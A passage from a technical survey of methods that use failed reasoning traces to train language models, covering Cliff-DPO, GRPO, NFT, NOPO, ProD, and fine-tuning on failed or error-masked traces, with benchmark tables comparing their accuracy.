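| cDPO | 84.7 | 49.1 | 66.4 | 54.0 |
| Cliff-DPO, uncertain cliffs | 84.6 | 50.8 | 66.8 | 53.7 |
| Cliff-DPO, sampled-off cliffs | 83.1 | 49.1 | 66.8 | 54.9 |

On Llama-3.1-8B, training on uncertain cliffs beat DPO on whole traces by 1.4 points on GSM8K and 3.2 on MATH-500, although it updated only about 21,000 tokens, compared with nearly 2 million for DPO. Cliff-DPO and cDPO performed about equally on GSM8K. Ko and colleagues did not include SFT, so the table cannot show whether any of these methods beats training on correct traces alone.

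Cliff-DPO had little effect on cliffs where the model gave the harmful token a probability close to 1. Lowering a token's logit by 1 takes its probability from 0.56 to 0.32, but only from 0.999 to 0.997. Training on these cliffs changed the harmful token's average probability by less than 0.1 percentage points. They made up 48% of the cliffs in Qwen3-8B and 30% in Qwen3-0.6B, so the method may be able to change a smaller share of cliffs in larger models.

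Searching for cliffs also takes a great deal of compute. Analysing the 1,610 traces took 4,047 GPU-hours, about 2.5 per trace, before any training. The search finds no cliffs on problems that are too hard for the model. In 30 failed traces by Llama-3.2-1B on AIME 2025, the success rate stayed below 5% throughout, so there was no drop to detect.

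## Learning from the model's own failures during training

Most of the losses discussed so far are used with a fixed set of traces. In online training, the current model attempts a batch of problems, a verifier labels the attempts, the model takes a few gradient steps, and the cycle repeats. This takes much more time than sampling once, as the comparison between FPA and GRPO showed, but the failed traces contain the model's recent mistakes, which changes what it can learn from them.

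The failures now come from the current model, so each mistake appears about as often as the model makes it. Low-probability wrong words rarely appear in the samples, so training rarely penalises them. This avoids much of the squeezing effect. Once the model stops making a mistake, that mistake no longer appears in the samples and training stops penalising it. Each batch also provides an estimate of every problem's success rate, written r in this section, though the estimate is rough with only eight samples.

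### GRPO as a contrastive method

GRPO uses the success rate to set the weight of each trace. It subtracts the average reward of a problem's samples from each reward and divides by their standard deviation. With rewards of 1 and 0, the weights are

correct trace: √((1 − r)/r)

failed trace: −√(r/(1 − r))

On problem B, with three correct traces out of eight, each correct trace has a weight of 1.29 and each failed one −0.77. On problem D, with one correct trace, the weights are 2.65 and −0.38. The total upward weight on a problem always equals the total downward weight. If each trace's gradient is a sum over its tokens, the first step on a problem with K samples therefore goes in the direction

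K √(r(1 − r)) × (average ∇log π of the correct traces − average ∇log π of the failed traces)

GRPO applies the symmetric contrastive loss to one problem at a time, with the most weight on problems that the model solves half the time. It does not form pairs, but like DPO it needs both correct and incorrect traces for the same problem. Problems A and C have only one kind, so they get no weight.

The symmetric loss tended to collapse on fixed traces. GRPO guards against this by clipping updates and sampling new traces. Clipping depends on R, a token's current probability divided by its probability under π_old, the model that generated the batch. With a typical clipping range of 0.2, a token in a failed trace stops contributing to the gradient once R falls below 0.8, and a token in a correct trace stops once R rises above 1.2. The next batch is sampled from the updated model, so it shows whether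 the model still makes the same mistake.

### Negative-aware Fine-Tuning

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *NFT*, arrive at almost the same update from supervised learning. (Huayu Chen, the first author, also led the work on NCA.) Their method, Negative-aware Fine-Tuning, starts from the fact that the old model's output is a mixture. A share r of it consists of correct traces, with distribution π⁺, and the rest consists of failed traces, with distribution π⁻:

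r π⁺(y|x) + (1 − r) π⁻(y|x) = π_old(y|x)

The aim is to turn the model into π⁺, which writes only correct traces. SFT does this by fitting the model to the correct traces. NFT also uses the failed ones. It solves the equation for π⁻ and puts the model being trained, π_θ, in the place of π⁺:

π_θ⁻(y|x) = [π_old(y|x) − r π_θ(y|x)] / (1 − r)

Every setting of the model's parameters thus implies a distribution over failed traces. NFT fits this distribution to the observed failures by ordinary maximum likelihood. Because π_θ appears in the formula with a minus sign, raising the probability of the failed traces under the implied distribution lowers their probability under the model itself.

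Suppose r is 0.25 and the old model gives a failed answer a probability of 0.20. The table shows what happens as training changes the new model's probability for that answer. The loss is −log(π_θ⁻/π_old).

| Probability under π_θ | Implied probability under π_θ⁻ | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.067 | 1.10 |
| 0.20 (start) | 0.200 | 0 |
| 0.04 | 0.253 | −0.24 |
| 0 | 0.267 | −0.29 |

Lowering the failed answer's probability from 0.20 to 0.04 raises its implied probability only from 0.20 to 0.253, and the implied probability cannot exceed 0.267. The gain from suppressing a failure is therefore bounded, whereas in gradient ascent the loss can fall without limit. Making the failed answer more likely raises the loss by much more than suppressing it lowers the loss.

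The downward weight on a failed trace also depends on the success rate r. It starts at r/(1 − r), which is 0.6 on problem B and 0.14 on problem D, while a correct trace starts with an upward weight of 1. In the example, the downward weight falls from 0.33 to 0.05 as the answer's probability drops to 0.04.

Chen and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, training on the failed traces alone recovers π⁺ exactly. SFT on the correct traces has the same optimum, so in this ideal case the failures add nothing to the successes. Any advantage of NFT over SFT must come from the limits of real training, such as having only a few samples per problem.

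In practice, Chen and colleagues apply the loss to each token, using R instead of the ratio for the whole trace. The mixture equation holds at each token only if r is the chance of success from that point in the trace. NFT uses the problem's overall success rate throughout, so the derivation becomes an approximation. After a fatal mistake the chance of success is close to zero, so an exact loss would hardly penalise the tokens that follow, but NFT penalises them along with the mistake.

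NFT drops problems on which every sample has the same label. It also limits the penalty on tokens that become more likely, and removing that limit lowered accuracy. NFT does not need a second model in memory, because the old model's probabilities can be stored during sampling.

On the first gradient step after sampling, NFT's gradient equals GRPO's if NFT weights each problem by √((1 − r)/r). With a weight of 1 − r, which the main experiments used, it equals that of Dr. GRPO, a variant that does not divide by the standard deviation. The methods differ once the model has moved away from π_old, when GRPO cuts a token's gradient to zero and NFT reduces it gradually. Chen and colleagues took 16 gradient steps per batch of samples, so most of their training happened after the model had moved away from π_old.

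### NFT against SFT, GRPO and DAPO

The comparison used two Qwen models and a public set of about 17,000 mathematics problems with whole-number answers. One difference between DAPO and GRPO is that DAPO skips problems whose samples all have the same label. The table shows average accuracy across six benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (%) | Qwen2.5-32B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.6 | 29.6 |
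| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | 48.3 | 52.8 |
| GRPO | 49.5 | – |
| DAPO | 51.2 | 59.9 |
| NFT | 51.7 | 59.2 |

NFT beat rejection-sampling fine-tuning by 3.4 points at 7B and 6.4 at 32B, and scored within a point of DAPO at both sizes. Chen and colleagues did not run GRPO at 32B. They note that correct traces alone account for about 80% of the total gain at that size.

The 32B gap is too large to dismiss as noise from small test sets. Much of it comes from AIME, but NFT also led by 9.7 points on OlympiadBench, which has many more problems. The failed traces may not explain all of the gap, because NFT also gave more weight to hard problems, while the rejection-sampling runs weighted every problem equally. Chen and colleagues found that this extra weight improves accuracy by itself.

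### Training on successes only or on failures only

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) used one run to train only on correct traces, raising their probability, and another to train only on failed traces, lowering theirs. Both runs sampled eight new traces per problem from the current model, using the 7,500 training problems of MATH. A third method, Weighted-REINFORCE, used both kinds of trace but gave correct ones a tenth as much weight as failed ones.

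The table shows pass@k for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which Zhu and colleagues estimated from 256 samples per problem.

| Training | MATH, k = 1 (%) | MATH, k = 16 (%) | MATH, k = 256 (%) | AIME 2025, k = 1 (%) | AIME 2025, k = 256 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 91.6 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct traces only | 74.1 | 86.2 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Failed traces only | 75.7 | 92.4 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
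| GRPO | 76.3 | 90.6 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Weighted-REINFORCE | 76.6 | 92.4 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

Training on failures alone raised pass@1 on MATH by 12.5 points, almost as much as GRPO did. Training on successes alone also raised pass@1, but it increased the share of MATH problems that the model failed in all 256 attempts from 3.1% to 8.8%. The AIME results at k = 256 are less informative because the untrained model and the failures-only model differ by only two problems.

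Zhu and colleagues ran the second model, Qwen3-4B, with its thinking mode switched off. Training on failures raised its pass@1 on MATH to 94.0% and GRPO raised it to 93.9%, close to the 94.5% the model scores with thinking switched on. Training on successes did not improve it. So the penalty on failures seems to have restored an ability the model already had, much as NSD may have done with the same family of models. The result may not carry over to models without that ability.

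### How training on successes reduces variety

The contrast between the two runs is surprising because their rewards differ only by a constant, and a constant does not change the expected on-policy gradient if the loss does not average over tokens. The contrast must come from the effects of using a limited number of samples.

Suppose a model is choosing its next reasoning step from two methods that work and one mistake. The table shows its probabilities after one unit step of training on a single sampled trace.

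| Next step | Before | After raising a sampled method 1 | After lowering a sampled mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method 1 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| Method 2 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| Mistake | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.32 |

Raising the probability of method 1 makes method 2 less likely, although method 2 is also correct, while lowering the probability of the mistake makes both methods more likely. Averaged over many samples, training only on successes and training only on failures change the three logits by exactly the same amounts (+0.15, +0.10 and −0.25). But with few samples, chance determines which correct method a successes-only run reinforces, and the model then samples that method more often. In a failures-only run, chance determines which mistakes the model unlearns first, which does less harm to pass@k.

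Measurements of entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many tokens, fit this account. Zhu and colleagues found that entropy fell quickly when the model trained only on successes, stayed near its original level when it trained only on failures, and fell more slowly with GRPO than with successes alone. Chen and colleagues saw entropy fall under rejection-sampling fine-tuning and rise under NFT.

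Losing variety can also hurt later training. In online training, a model learns to solve a hard problem only after it happens to sample a correct trace for it, which rarely happens if the model always tries the same approach.

### Failures alone are an unstable signal

Zhu and colleagues found that accuracy declined noticeably when they trained only on failures for hundreds of steps. Weighted-REINFORCE avoided this decline, so giving correct traces even a small positive weight helps to prevent it.

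Results on other models are even less favourable. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) repeated the split on three models and compared it with DAPO.

- On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, either half of the signal improved the training reward, but less than both together. Failures-only training matched DAPO on pass@32.
- On a 7B model already fine-tuned on traces from DeepSeek-R1, either half alone made reasoning worse.
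- On Qwen3-8B-Base, failures-only training made no steady progress and eventually produced garbled text. Successes-only training led the model to guess answers without working them out.

One would expect this garbled text from a penalty that shifts probability away from the model's most likely tokens without specifically shifting it toward correct ones.

Tang and colleagues varied the relative weight of correct and failed traces when training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and accuracy on the validation problems was highest when correct traces had half the weight of failed ones. REDI, which trains on a fixed set of failures, needed more weight on correct traces than on failed ones. Sampling new traces during training seems to let a model tolerate a heavier penalty on failures, though the two experiments also differ in their models, losses and sources of failures.

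### The case for accepted samples alone

Xiong and colleagues tested how much of GRPO's performance depends on failed traces. RAFT, their name for online rejection-sampling fine-tuning, trains only on correct traces. Their improved version, RAFT++, adds GRPO's probability ratio and clipping. Reinforce trains on both correct and failed traces, with rewards of 1 and −1. Reinforce-Rej does the same after dropping problems whose samples are all correct or all failed. The table shows average accuracy over three mathematics benchmarks.

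| Training | Failed traces used | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (%) | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAFT | None | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | None | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| Reinforce | All | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| Reinforce-Rej | From problems with mixed results | 56.4 | 28.5 |
| GRPO | From problems with mixed results | 56.3 | 28.4 |

GRPO led plain RAFT by 4.0 points on Qwen, but adding the importance ratio and clipping to RAFT closed 3.8 points of that gap without using any failed traces. On Llama, the same additions closed 1.7 of 2.5 points. This weakens the 7B result for NFT, which used the same Qwen model. NFT led its rejection-sampling baseline by 3.4 points there, but that baseline had no clipping, and one as strong as RAFT++ might have closed much of the gap. No such comparison exists at 32B, where NFT's lead was larger.

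Reinforce, which trains on every failure, performed worse than RAFT++, which trains on none, on both models. On Llama it also performed worse than plain RAFT. To find out why, Xiong and colleagues removed different groups of problems from the Llama runs. Removing the problems with no correct sample gave the largest improvement, while removing those with only correct samples did little. They conclude that GRPO's advantage over Reinforce comes mostly from ignoring the problems on which every sample fails.

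One of their own results fits this conclusion poorly: subtracting each problem's average reward also gives zero weight to problems with only failures, yet that variant did not improve on plain Reinforce. Removing a problem may have a different effect from giving it zero weight, for example because removal changes the number of traces over which the loss is averaged. The ablation covers only one model, so the explanation needs more testing.

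### How far the two findings conflict

Zhu and colleagues and Xiong and colleagues largely agree that correct traces can be nearly enough for pass@1. In Zhu and colleagues' study, training only on successes scored 2.2 points below GRPO on MATH, but about a point above it on AIME 2025 and AMC23. Both studies found that successes-only training learns quickly at first, loses entropy and then falls behind. Zhu and colleagues found that ignoring failures mainly hurt pass@k at larger k, which Xiong and colleagues did not report, so failed traces still matter for variety.

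The two studies disagree about problems like C, which have no correct sample. Failures-only training penalises every failed trace, including those on such problems, while Xiong and colleagues found that penalising those traces was harmful. The studies had very different numbers of these problems. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 88% of MATH test problems at least once in eight attempts, so about 12% were like C. The Llama model started at 13% accuracy on its test problems. If its training problems were equally hard, at least 57% of them would have had no correct trace in four samples.

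A heavy penalty on these problems can make training collapse even with a favourable model. *NGRPO* (Nan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH with the rewards of Weighted-REINFORCE, which are −1 for failed traces and 0.1 for correct ones. Some runs were stable, but in others the number of fully solved problems dropped sharply. Training became less stable as the penalty grew relative to the reward.

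NGRPO keeps problems on which every trace fails and computes GRPO's weights as if each group contained one additional correct trace. Eight failures on problem C then get a weight of −0.35 each instead of 0. Training does not imitate the imaginary trace, which only changes the average and standard deviation used to compute the weights. To limit the penalty, NGRPO also clips updates on failed traces more tightly than those on correct ones.

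On MATH, NGRPO scored 76.7% at pass@1 and 96.5% at pass@256, compared with 76.2% and 95.2% for GRPO. The gain is small, but it suggests that failures on unsolved problems need not be harmful if their weight is limited. The AIME 2025 results are too noisy to add much evidence. Weighted-REINFORCE scored 56.7% at pass@256 in the original study and 50.0% when Nan and colleagues reran it, a difference as large as most of the gaps between methods.

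### When a failed label is more reliable than a correct one

Training only on failures has a clearer use when the verifier sometimes accepts wrong answers. A program that fails a test is certainly wrong, but one that passes a few public tests may still have a bug. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), a separate team from those behind CPO and REDI, measured how often this happens in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, before training two Qwen3 models. About a fifth of the accepted programs were wrong on one coding benchmark, and about two thirds on another.

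NOPO never raises the probability of an accepted trace. It penalises each rejected trace with a weight that shrinks as the trace becomes less likely than it was under the reference model, and multiplies that weight by the share of the problem's samples that the verifier accepted. The multiplier is 3/8 on problem B, 1/8 on D and 0 on C. At the start of training, NOPO therefore gives rejected traces the same weights as Dr. GRPO does, but leaves out the accepted ones.

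Across five coding, logic and mathematics benchmarks, the 4B model's average pass@16 was 46.9% untrained, 48.9% with GRPO, 50.7% with Weighted-REINFORCE and 52.9% with NOPO. The corresponding figures for the 8B model were 44.9%, 48.3%, 48.8% and 52.1%. The main comparison does not include SFT on accepted traces. It reports only pass@16, the kind of measure on which penalising failures already appeared to work well, so it does not show whether NOPO improves accuracy on a single attempt.

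### Agents that learn from their own unsuccessful attempts

In each turn, an agent writes a thought, runs code or a web search, and reads the result. Small models fine-tuned on a larger model's successful runs often get stuck, repeating a search that has already failed. Cao, Sathe and colleagues (2026) use these stuck runs as negative examples in *Progress-Aware Distillation for Mitigating Stagnation in Small Language Model Agents*.

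The ProD method begins with SFT of a small model on successful runs by GPT-4.1. The small model then attempts each training question once. ProD pairs each attempt, as the negative, with GPT-4.1's successful run on the same question and applies a loss like CPO-SimPO's, but with a variable margin. The margin is larger if the small model's answer was wrong or if it repeated itself more than GPT-4.1 did. Attempts that reached the right answer are also used as negatives, usually with a smaller margin.

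Cao and colleagues tested eight models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics and on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several sources. Average accuracy was 4.7 points higher with ProD than with SFT. They had chosen settings using these same test questions, which may have inflated the gain, but ProD also led by 4.9 points on three other test sets.

The most relevant control used the same attempts for rejection-sampling SFT, which trains only on those with correct answers. Over three seeds, ProD improved average accuracy for both models on both tasks, while rejection sampling improved it in none of these four cases. Rejection sampling also made the agents repeat themselves more. For Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics, it raised a repetition score from 0.64 to 0.77, while ProD lowered the score to 0.30. A successful attempt can contain several useless repetitions before the answer,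 and SFT trains the model to imitate those too.

Unlike rejection-sampling SFT, ProD also keeps training on GPT-4.1's runs, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of using failures. The extra SFT on those runs probably explains little of the gain, because Cao and colleagues had already trained the starting models for up to five epochs and kept the best checkpoint, which for most models came after three epochs.

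Other controls suggest that the form of the loss matters as much as the negatives. The table shows accuracy averaged over the two tasks. DPO and SimPO also used the small models' own attempts.

| Training | Qwen3-4B (%) | Llama-3.1-8B (%) | Gemma-3-4B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 74.2 | 61.8 | 56.4 |
| DPO | 74.4 | 62.7 | 53.8 |
| SimPO | 74.1 | 64.9 | 56.7 |
| ProD, margin from correctness only | 76.4 | 66.2 | 59.6 |
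| ProD | 78.0 | 67.2 | 61.0 |

Neither DPO nor SimPO reliably beat SFT, even when trained on fresh failures from the model itself. ProD gained 2.2 to 4.4 points over SFT when its margin depended only on whether the answer was right, which was more than half of its full gain on each model. Measuring repetition as well added 1.0 to 1.6 points.

In the main experiments, Cao and colleagues sampled the attempts only once, before ProD training began. They also ran four rounds of sampling and training on mathematics with Llama-3.2-3B, collecting new attempts from the latest model each time. Accuracy rose from 55.5% after SFT to 58.6%, 61.2% and 62.1% over the first three rounds, then fell to 61.0% in the fourth.

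## Fine-tuning on failed traces as if they were correct

Several recent studies trained models to imitate failed traces with the ordinary SFT loss, and the models got better at reasoning, often nearly as much as models trained on correct traces. Every contrastive objective is instead based on the assumption that models should avoid failed traces.

### Failed-only against correct-only training

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, ran the most direct comparison. They had Qwen3-4B write 16 traces for each of 3,000 mathematics problems. A rule-based verifier accepted 22,222 of these and rejected 25,778. They then fine-tuned each of four models for three epochs on either the accepted or the rejected traces. The table shows average pass@1 over five mathematics benchmarks.

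| Student model | Untrained (%) | Correct traces (%) | Failed traces (%) | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 6.9 | 26.5 | 25.9 | 97% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 19.1 | 42.8 | 43.2 | 102% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.1 | 39.2 | 38.0 | 94% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.5 | 29.2 | 26.7 | 79% |

Yu and colleagues repeated the runs with a second loss, which maximises each token's probability instead of its logarithm. Across both losses, failed-only training reached 97.7% of the accuracy of correct-only training. This overstates the benefit of failed-only training because it includes accuracy the models had before either kind of training. Failed-only training produced 94.7% of the accuracy gain that correct-only training did. With the ordinary SFT loss, the two kinds of training also gave scores within 1.6 points of each other on average across tests of general knowledge, science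 and coding.

The correct traces come mostly from easy problems and the failed traces mostly from hard ones, so the harder problems might have made up for the errors. Two other experiments make this unlikely. Qwen3-8B-Base improved about as much when trained on 444 problems it could already solve at least seven times in eight as when trained on 3,000 random problems. Training on 500 problems with 128 samples each worked as well as training on 16,000 with four each.

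The students do not seem to have memorised the mistakes. Three epochs of fine-tuning on wrong solutions raised Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy on the training problems from 13.1% to 34.6%, compared with 36.4% after training on correct solutions.

Yu and colleagues conclude that SFT on long traces mainly teaches a model how to work through a problem, such as by splitting it into parts and carrying a derivation through, and that a failed trace can demonstrate this too. In one of their examples, the task is to multiply a long chain of fractions in which most terms cancel. The failed trace starts the chain one term too late but cancels everything correctly, and gets 503/2 instead of 502. The pass@16 results fit this explanation. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 62.8% at pass@16. Both kinds of training raised this only to about 70% but more than doubled pass@1, which suggests that most of the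 gain came from the model solving more reliably what it could already solve occasionally.

Other work also suggests that structure matters. *Stepwise-Querying* (2026) found that students trained on unfiltered traces outperformed those trained only on correct ones, and cites an earlier study in which shuffling or deleting steps did more damage than wrong answers. However, Yu and colleagues caution that a competent model wrote their failed traces and that many are near misses, so their result applies to local slips, not to reasoning that has broken down completely.

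Failed traces may be most useful when correct ones are scarce. Qwen3-1.7B-Base scored 20.4% after training on 512 correct traces and 26.4% when Yu and colleagues added five failed traces for every correct one. The benefit shrank as the number of correct traces grew. Adding failed traces made the dataset and the number of training steps six times as large, so the experiment shows that adding them helped, but not how they compare with the same number of extra correct traces.

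### Closeness to the student's own writing

In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) added human-written solutions to the comparison. Gemma-2-27B wrote 64 traces for each training problem. If a problem had both correct and failed traces, the researchers picked one of each. The table shows the best accuracy that a smaller student, Gemma-2-2B, reached during training. MBPP is a set of short Python programming tasks.

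| Test | Human solutions (%) | Failed model traces (%) | Correct model traces (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 17 | 19 | 23 |
| GSM8K | 29 | 40 | 38 |
| MBPP | 22 | 26 | 29 |
| Countdown | – | 16 | 36 |

Training on failed traces gave higher accuracy than training on human solutions on all three tests for which human solutions existed. Chandra and colleagues attribute this to the traces being closer to what the student would write itself. At the start of training on MATH, the student's loss was 0.86 on human solutions, 0.57 on correct model traces and 0.58 on failed ones. To test this explanation, they had the 27B model paraphrase the human solutions without adding details. Training on the paraphrases instead of the originals raised Gemma-2-9B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 30% to 37%, compared with 34% for correct model traces. But the paraphrases were only slightly more predictable to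 the base model than the originals, so something else, such as a clearer layout, may also have helped.

A low starting loss does not by itself make traces useful for training. Chandra and colleagues had the 27B model write thoroughly flawed solutions, with invented formulas and false lemmas. Gemma-2-2B's starting loss on these was 0.59, about the same as on the other model-written traces. Yet after training on them alone, it scored 8% on MATH-500, below the 12% it scored with no training. When a quarter of the traces were flawed and the rest correct, it scored 18%, close to the 19% it scored after training on ordinary failed traces. This suggests that ordinary failed traces contain a lot of sound reasoning.

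On Countdown, failed traces were much less useful. Three student models scored 16% to 21% after training on them and 34% to 38% after training on correct ones. A Countdown solution is mostly a search for the right operations, so a model learns less from a search that misses the target. Answers can also be checked exactly, so the failed set contains no correct ones.

### Better transfer from mathematics to other subjects

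In Tian, Ma and colleagues' *Learning from Mistakes* (2026), models fine-tuned on failed traces did better outside mathematics, the training subject, than models fine-tuned on correct ones. Qwen3-8B wrote the traces by solving problems from the OpenMathReasoning dataset, and five student models trained for 20 epochs on about 3,600 traces, either all correct or all failed. The table shows average accuracy on four mathematics tests and three general reasoning tests.

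| Student model | Mathematics, correct traces (%) | Mathematics, failed traces (%) | General, correct traces (%) | General, failed traces (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38.6 | 37.2 | 41.5 | 52.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.5 | 53.5 | 51.4 | 66.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 68.2 | 63.8 | 65.9 | 75.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.0 | 74.1 | 71.3 | 81.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7 | 20.5 | 36.7 | 51.1 |

Models trained on failed traces scored an average of 12 points higher on the general tests than models trained on correct ones. Tian and colleagues argue that mistakes are more varied than correct solutions, which keeps the model from overfitting to a few templates. In support, they found that the training loss fell more slowly on failed traces and that the models trained on them spread their probability over more tokens.

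Their error analysis suggests another explanation. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro classify the error in each failed trace, and for 2,599 of the 3,660 mathematics traces it blamed a wrong reference answer or a verifier that misread a correct answer. If Gemini was right, about 71% of these "failed" traces were not failures, and the set was mostly correct solutions to problems whose answers are hard to check.

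Such a set may teach a student to answer more flexibly. The general tests include many multiple-choice questions, and a student trained only on answers that a mathematics verifier can read may reply with a value instead of an option. This could explain why Llama's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, fell from 66.5% before training to 42.0% after training on correct mathematics traces. Counting the unreadable answers would show how much of the 12 points comes from this.

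Overfitting explains the results less well. After five epochs, the 7B student already scored 14 points lower on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, when trained on correct traces than on failed ones. Its score then rose slightly over the next 15 epochs, whereas overfitting should have lowered it.

Tian and colleagues ran the same comparison with traces for MMLU questions, where Gemini placed only 23% of the failures in that category. Fine-tuning on the failed traces lowered the four Qwen students' accuracy by 2 to 5 points on the general tests, which now matched the subject of the training data. It still raised accuracy on mathematics by an average of 2 points across all five students.

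Their method, GLOW (Gain-based Loss Weighting), trains on both sets and ignores the labels. It weights each trace by how much its loss fell since the previous epoch, Δ:

w = α(1 − σ(βΔ))

With α = 1 and β = 12, a trace whose loss did not change has a weight of 0.5, and one whose loss fell by 0.1 has a weight of 0.23. Training therefore concentrates on traces that the model is slow to learn, which early on are mostly failed ones. After training on mathematics, GLOW scored higher than ordinary SFT on the same mixed data, by an average of 2.4 points on mathematics and 1.1 on the general tests. Nearly half of the mathematics gain comes from a test with only 40 problems. Including the failed traces made a much larger difference on the general tests, raising the 7B student's average from 51.4% to 65.6% before any reweighting.

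### What a final-answer label misses

Chandra and colleagues read ten correct and ten failed traces by Gemma-2-27B. They judged four of the correct traces fundamentally flawed and found only minor problems in six of the failed ones.

Correct traces can also be poor training data, even when they contain no obvious error. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared two sets of traces that had all passed the verifier. For one set, the model writing the traces had been shown the answer, and students trained on that set did worse. STaR's hints also produce traces written with access to the answer.

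Correcting a teacher's failed traces may do little to make them better for training. In *Recursive Offline Distillation via Entropy Gain Sampling and Answer Mixing*, Goncharov, Vyazhev and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher the right answer whenever it had failed and asked it to revise its reasoning. The students' average accuracy on MMLU-Pro rose from 51.6% to 52.5%, and it did not rise at all with a shorter limit on reasoning at test time. However, the teacher was a strong model that probably failed few questions, so there may have been little to correct.

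### Preference pairs with the labels reversed

Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), a different team from SPEAR's, tested in *Decomposing the Delta* whether reversing the correctness label in a preference pair makes the model worse, as it should if the label carried all the information in the pair. They used DPO to train Nemotron-8B, a model already trained for reasoning, on pairs of traces from a smaller model in the same family. The pairs covered all four combinations of preferred and rejected traces: correct over failed, correct over correct, failed over failed, and failed over correct.

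All four types of preference pair improved on the mathematics baseline of about 71.1%, even the reversed pairs, which preferred failed traces to correct ones. Preferring correct to failed traces gave the highest score, 73.0%, and preferring one failed trace to another gave the lowest, 71.9%.

These differences are small, and some of the improvement may be noise. If the preferred trace in a failed–failed pair is picked at random, training is as likely to raise each trace's probability as to lower it, so the first DPO step is zero in expectation. A gain of 0.8 points from such pairs may therefore show how much scores vary for reasons unrelated to the pairs. The experiment is better evidence that reversed labels do little damage than that they help.

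In one case from the same study, comparing traces worked better than imitating them. SFT on traces from a weak 7B model lowered Nemotron-8B's accuracy, but DPO that preferred those traces to ones from an even weaker 3B model raised it by about as much as DPO on verified traces from DeepSeek-R1. The gain came from the difference in quality between the two models' traces, and pairing them required no verifier. When Lee and colleagues had a language model rate several aspects of quality, how well each step followed from the last was the most reliable guide to which pairs were useful. Training on the 5,000 pairs with the largest differences in quality worked about as well as training on all 16,500.

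### When imitating errors does harm

Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, found that fine-tuning on correct GSM8K solutions with errors inserted clearly reduced accuracy. Each dataset had one type of error, such as adding where the solution should subtract, in either the first or the last equation. A program carried the error through the remaining steps. They trained OLMo-2-1B on 361 versions of the data. The chance that at least one of two answers was right averaged 13.8% when every trace contained an error, compared with 43.6% for clean data. Errors in the first equation did more damage than errors in the last.

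These errors are systematic, unlike natural ones. If the first equation in every trace has the wrong operator, the student can learn to use the wrong operator. Yu and colleagues' 25,778 failed traces presumably contain many kinds of mistakes, whose effects may largely cancel out while the sound steps reinforce each other.

Fine-tuning on traces with correct reasoning but a wrong final answer gave the worst results. Such traces train the model to disregard its own reasoning when it answers. In a natural failed trace, the wrong answer usually follows from the reasoning, so the model can still learn to base its answer on its reasoning.

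Small models may also have more trouble picking out the useful parts of a failure. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) trained students on runs in which a model types commands into a terminal. An 8B student solved 3.5% of test tasks after training on 2,500 failed runs by DeepSeek-V3.2, and 10.5% after training on 8,100 successful ones. A 32B student trained on the same failed runs did better than one trained on 8,100 successful runs by Claude Opus 4.6. The 8B student may have done worse with the failed runs partly because there were fewer of them.

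### Imitating only the sound steps

A compromise is to train on failed traces but not on the mistakes in them. Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* with software agents, which fix bugs in real code over many steps. Claude 4 Sonnet judged every step of 5,000 failed runs and marked 7% of them as harmful. These steps stay in the context but have zero weight in the SFT loss, so the student is trained on what the agent did after each mistake but not on the mistake itself. The table shows the share of issues that a 32B student resolved on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports.

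| Training data | Resolved (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 7.0 |
| 5,000 failed runs | 28.5 |
| 5,000 successful runs | 30.9 |
| Both, with no masking | 28.5 |
| Both, masking harmful steps in failed runs | 32.2 |
| Both, masking harmful steps in all runs | 29.4 |

Fine-tuning on failed runs alone produced 90% of the improvement that fine-tuning on successful runs did, much as in Yu and colleagues' mathematics experiment. But adding unmasked failures to the successful runs lowered the score by 2.4 points.

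Masking beat training on successes alone by 1.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 2.3. The gain is uncertain because models that differ only in their random seed can differ by about 1.1 points. A comparison on failed runs alone is more convincing. Slinko and colleagues trained three models without masking and two with it, and masking again added about a point.

In the last row of the table, masking the 4% of steps marked harmful in successful runs lowered performance by 2.8 points, which is hard to reconcile with the idea behind the method. The judge's errors may explain this. On 444 steps that the researchers labelled by hand, it found only 28% of the harmful ones, and 40% of the steps it marked harmful were not. A more accurate judge might produce a larger gain.

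### How imitation and suppression can both help

Contrastive training has also raised accuracy by making failed traces less likely, as in REDI's gain over five epochs of SFT. A rough decomposition shows how both findings can hold. Let s be the part of the gradient that correct and failed traces share, which covers the format, the habit of working in steps, and sound reasoning common to both. Let c be what only the correct traces add, and e what only the failed ones add. The updates are then

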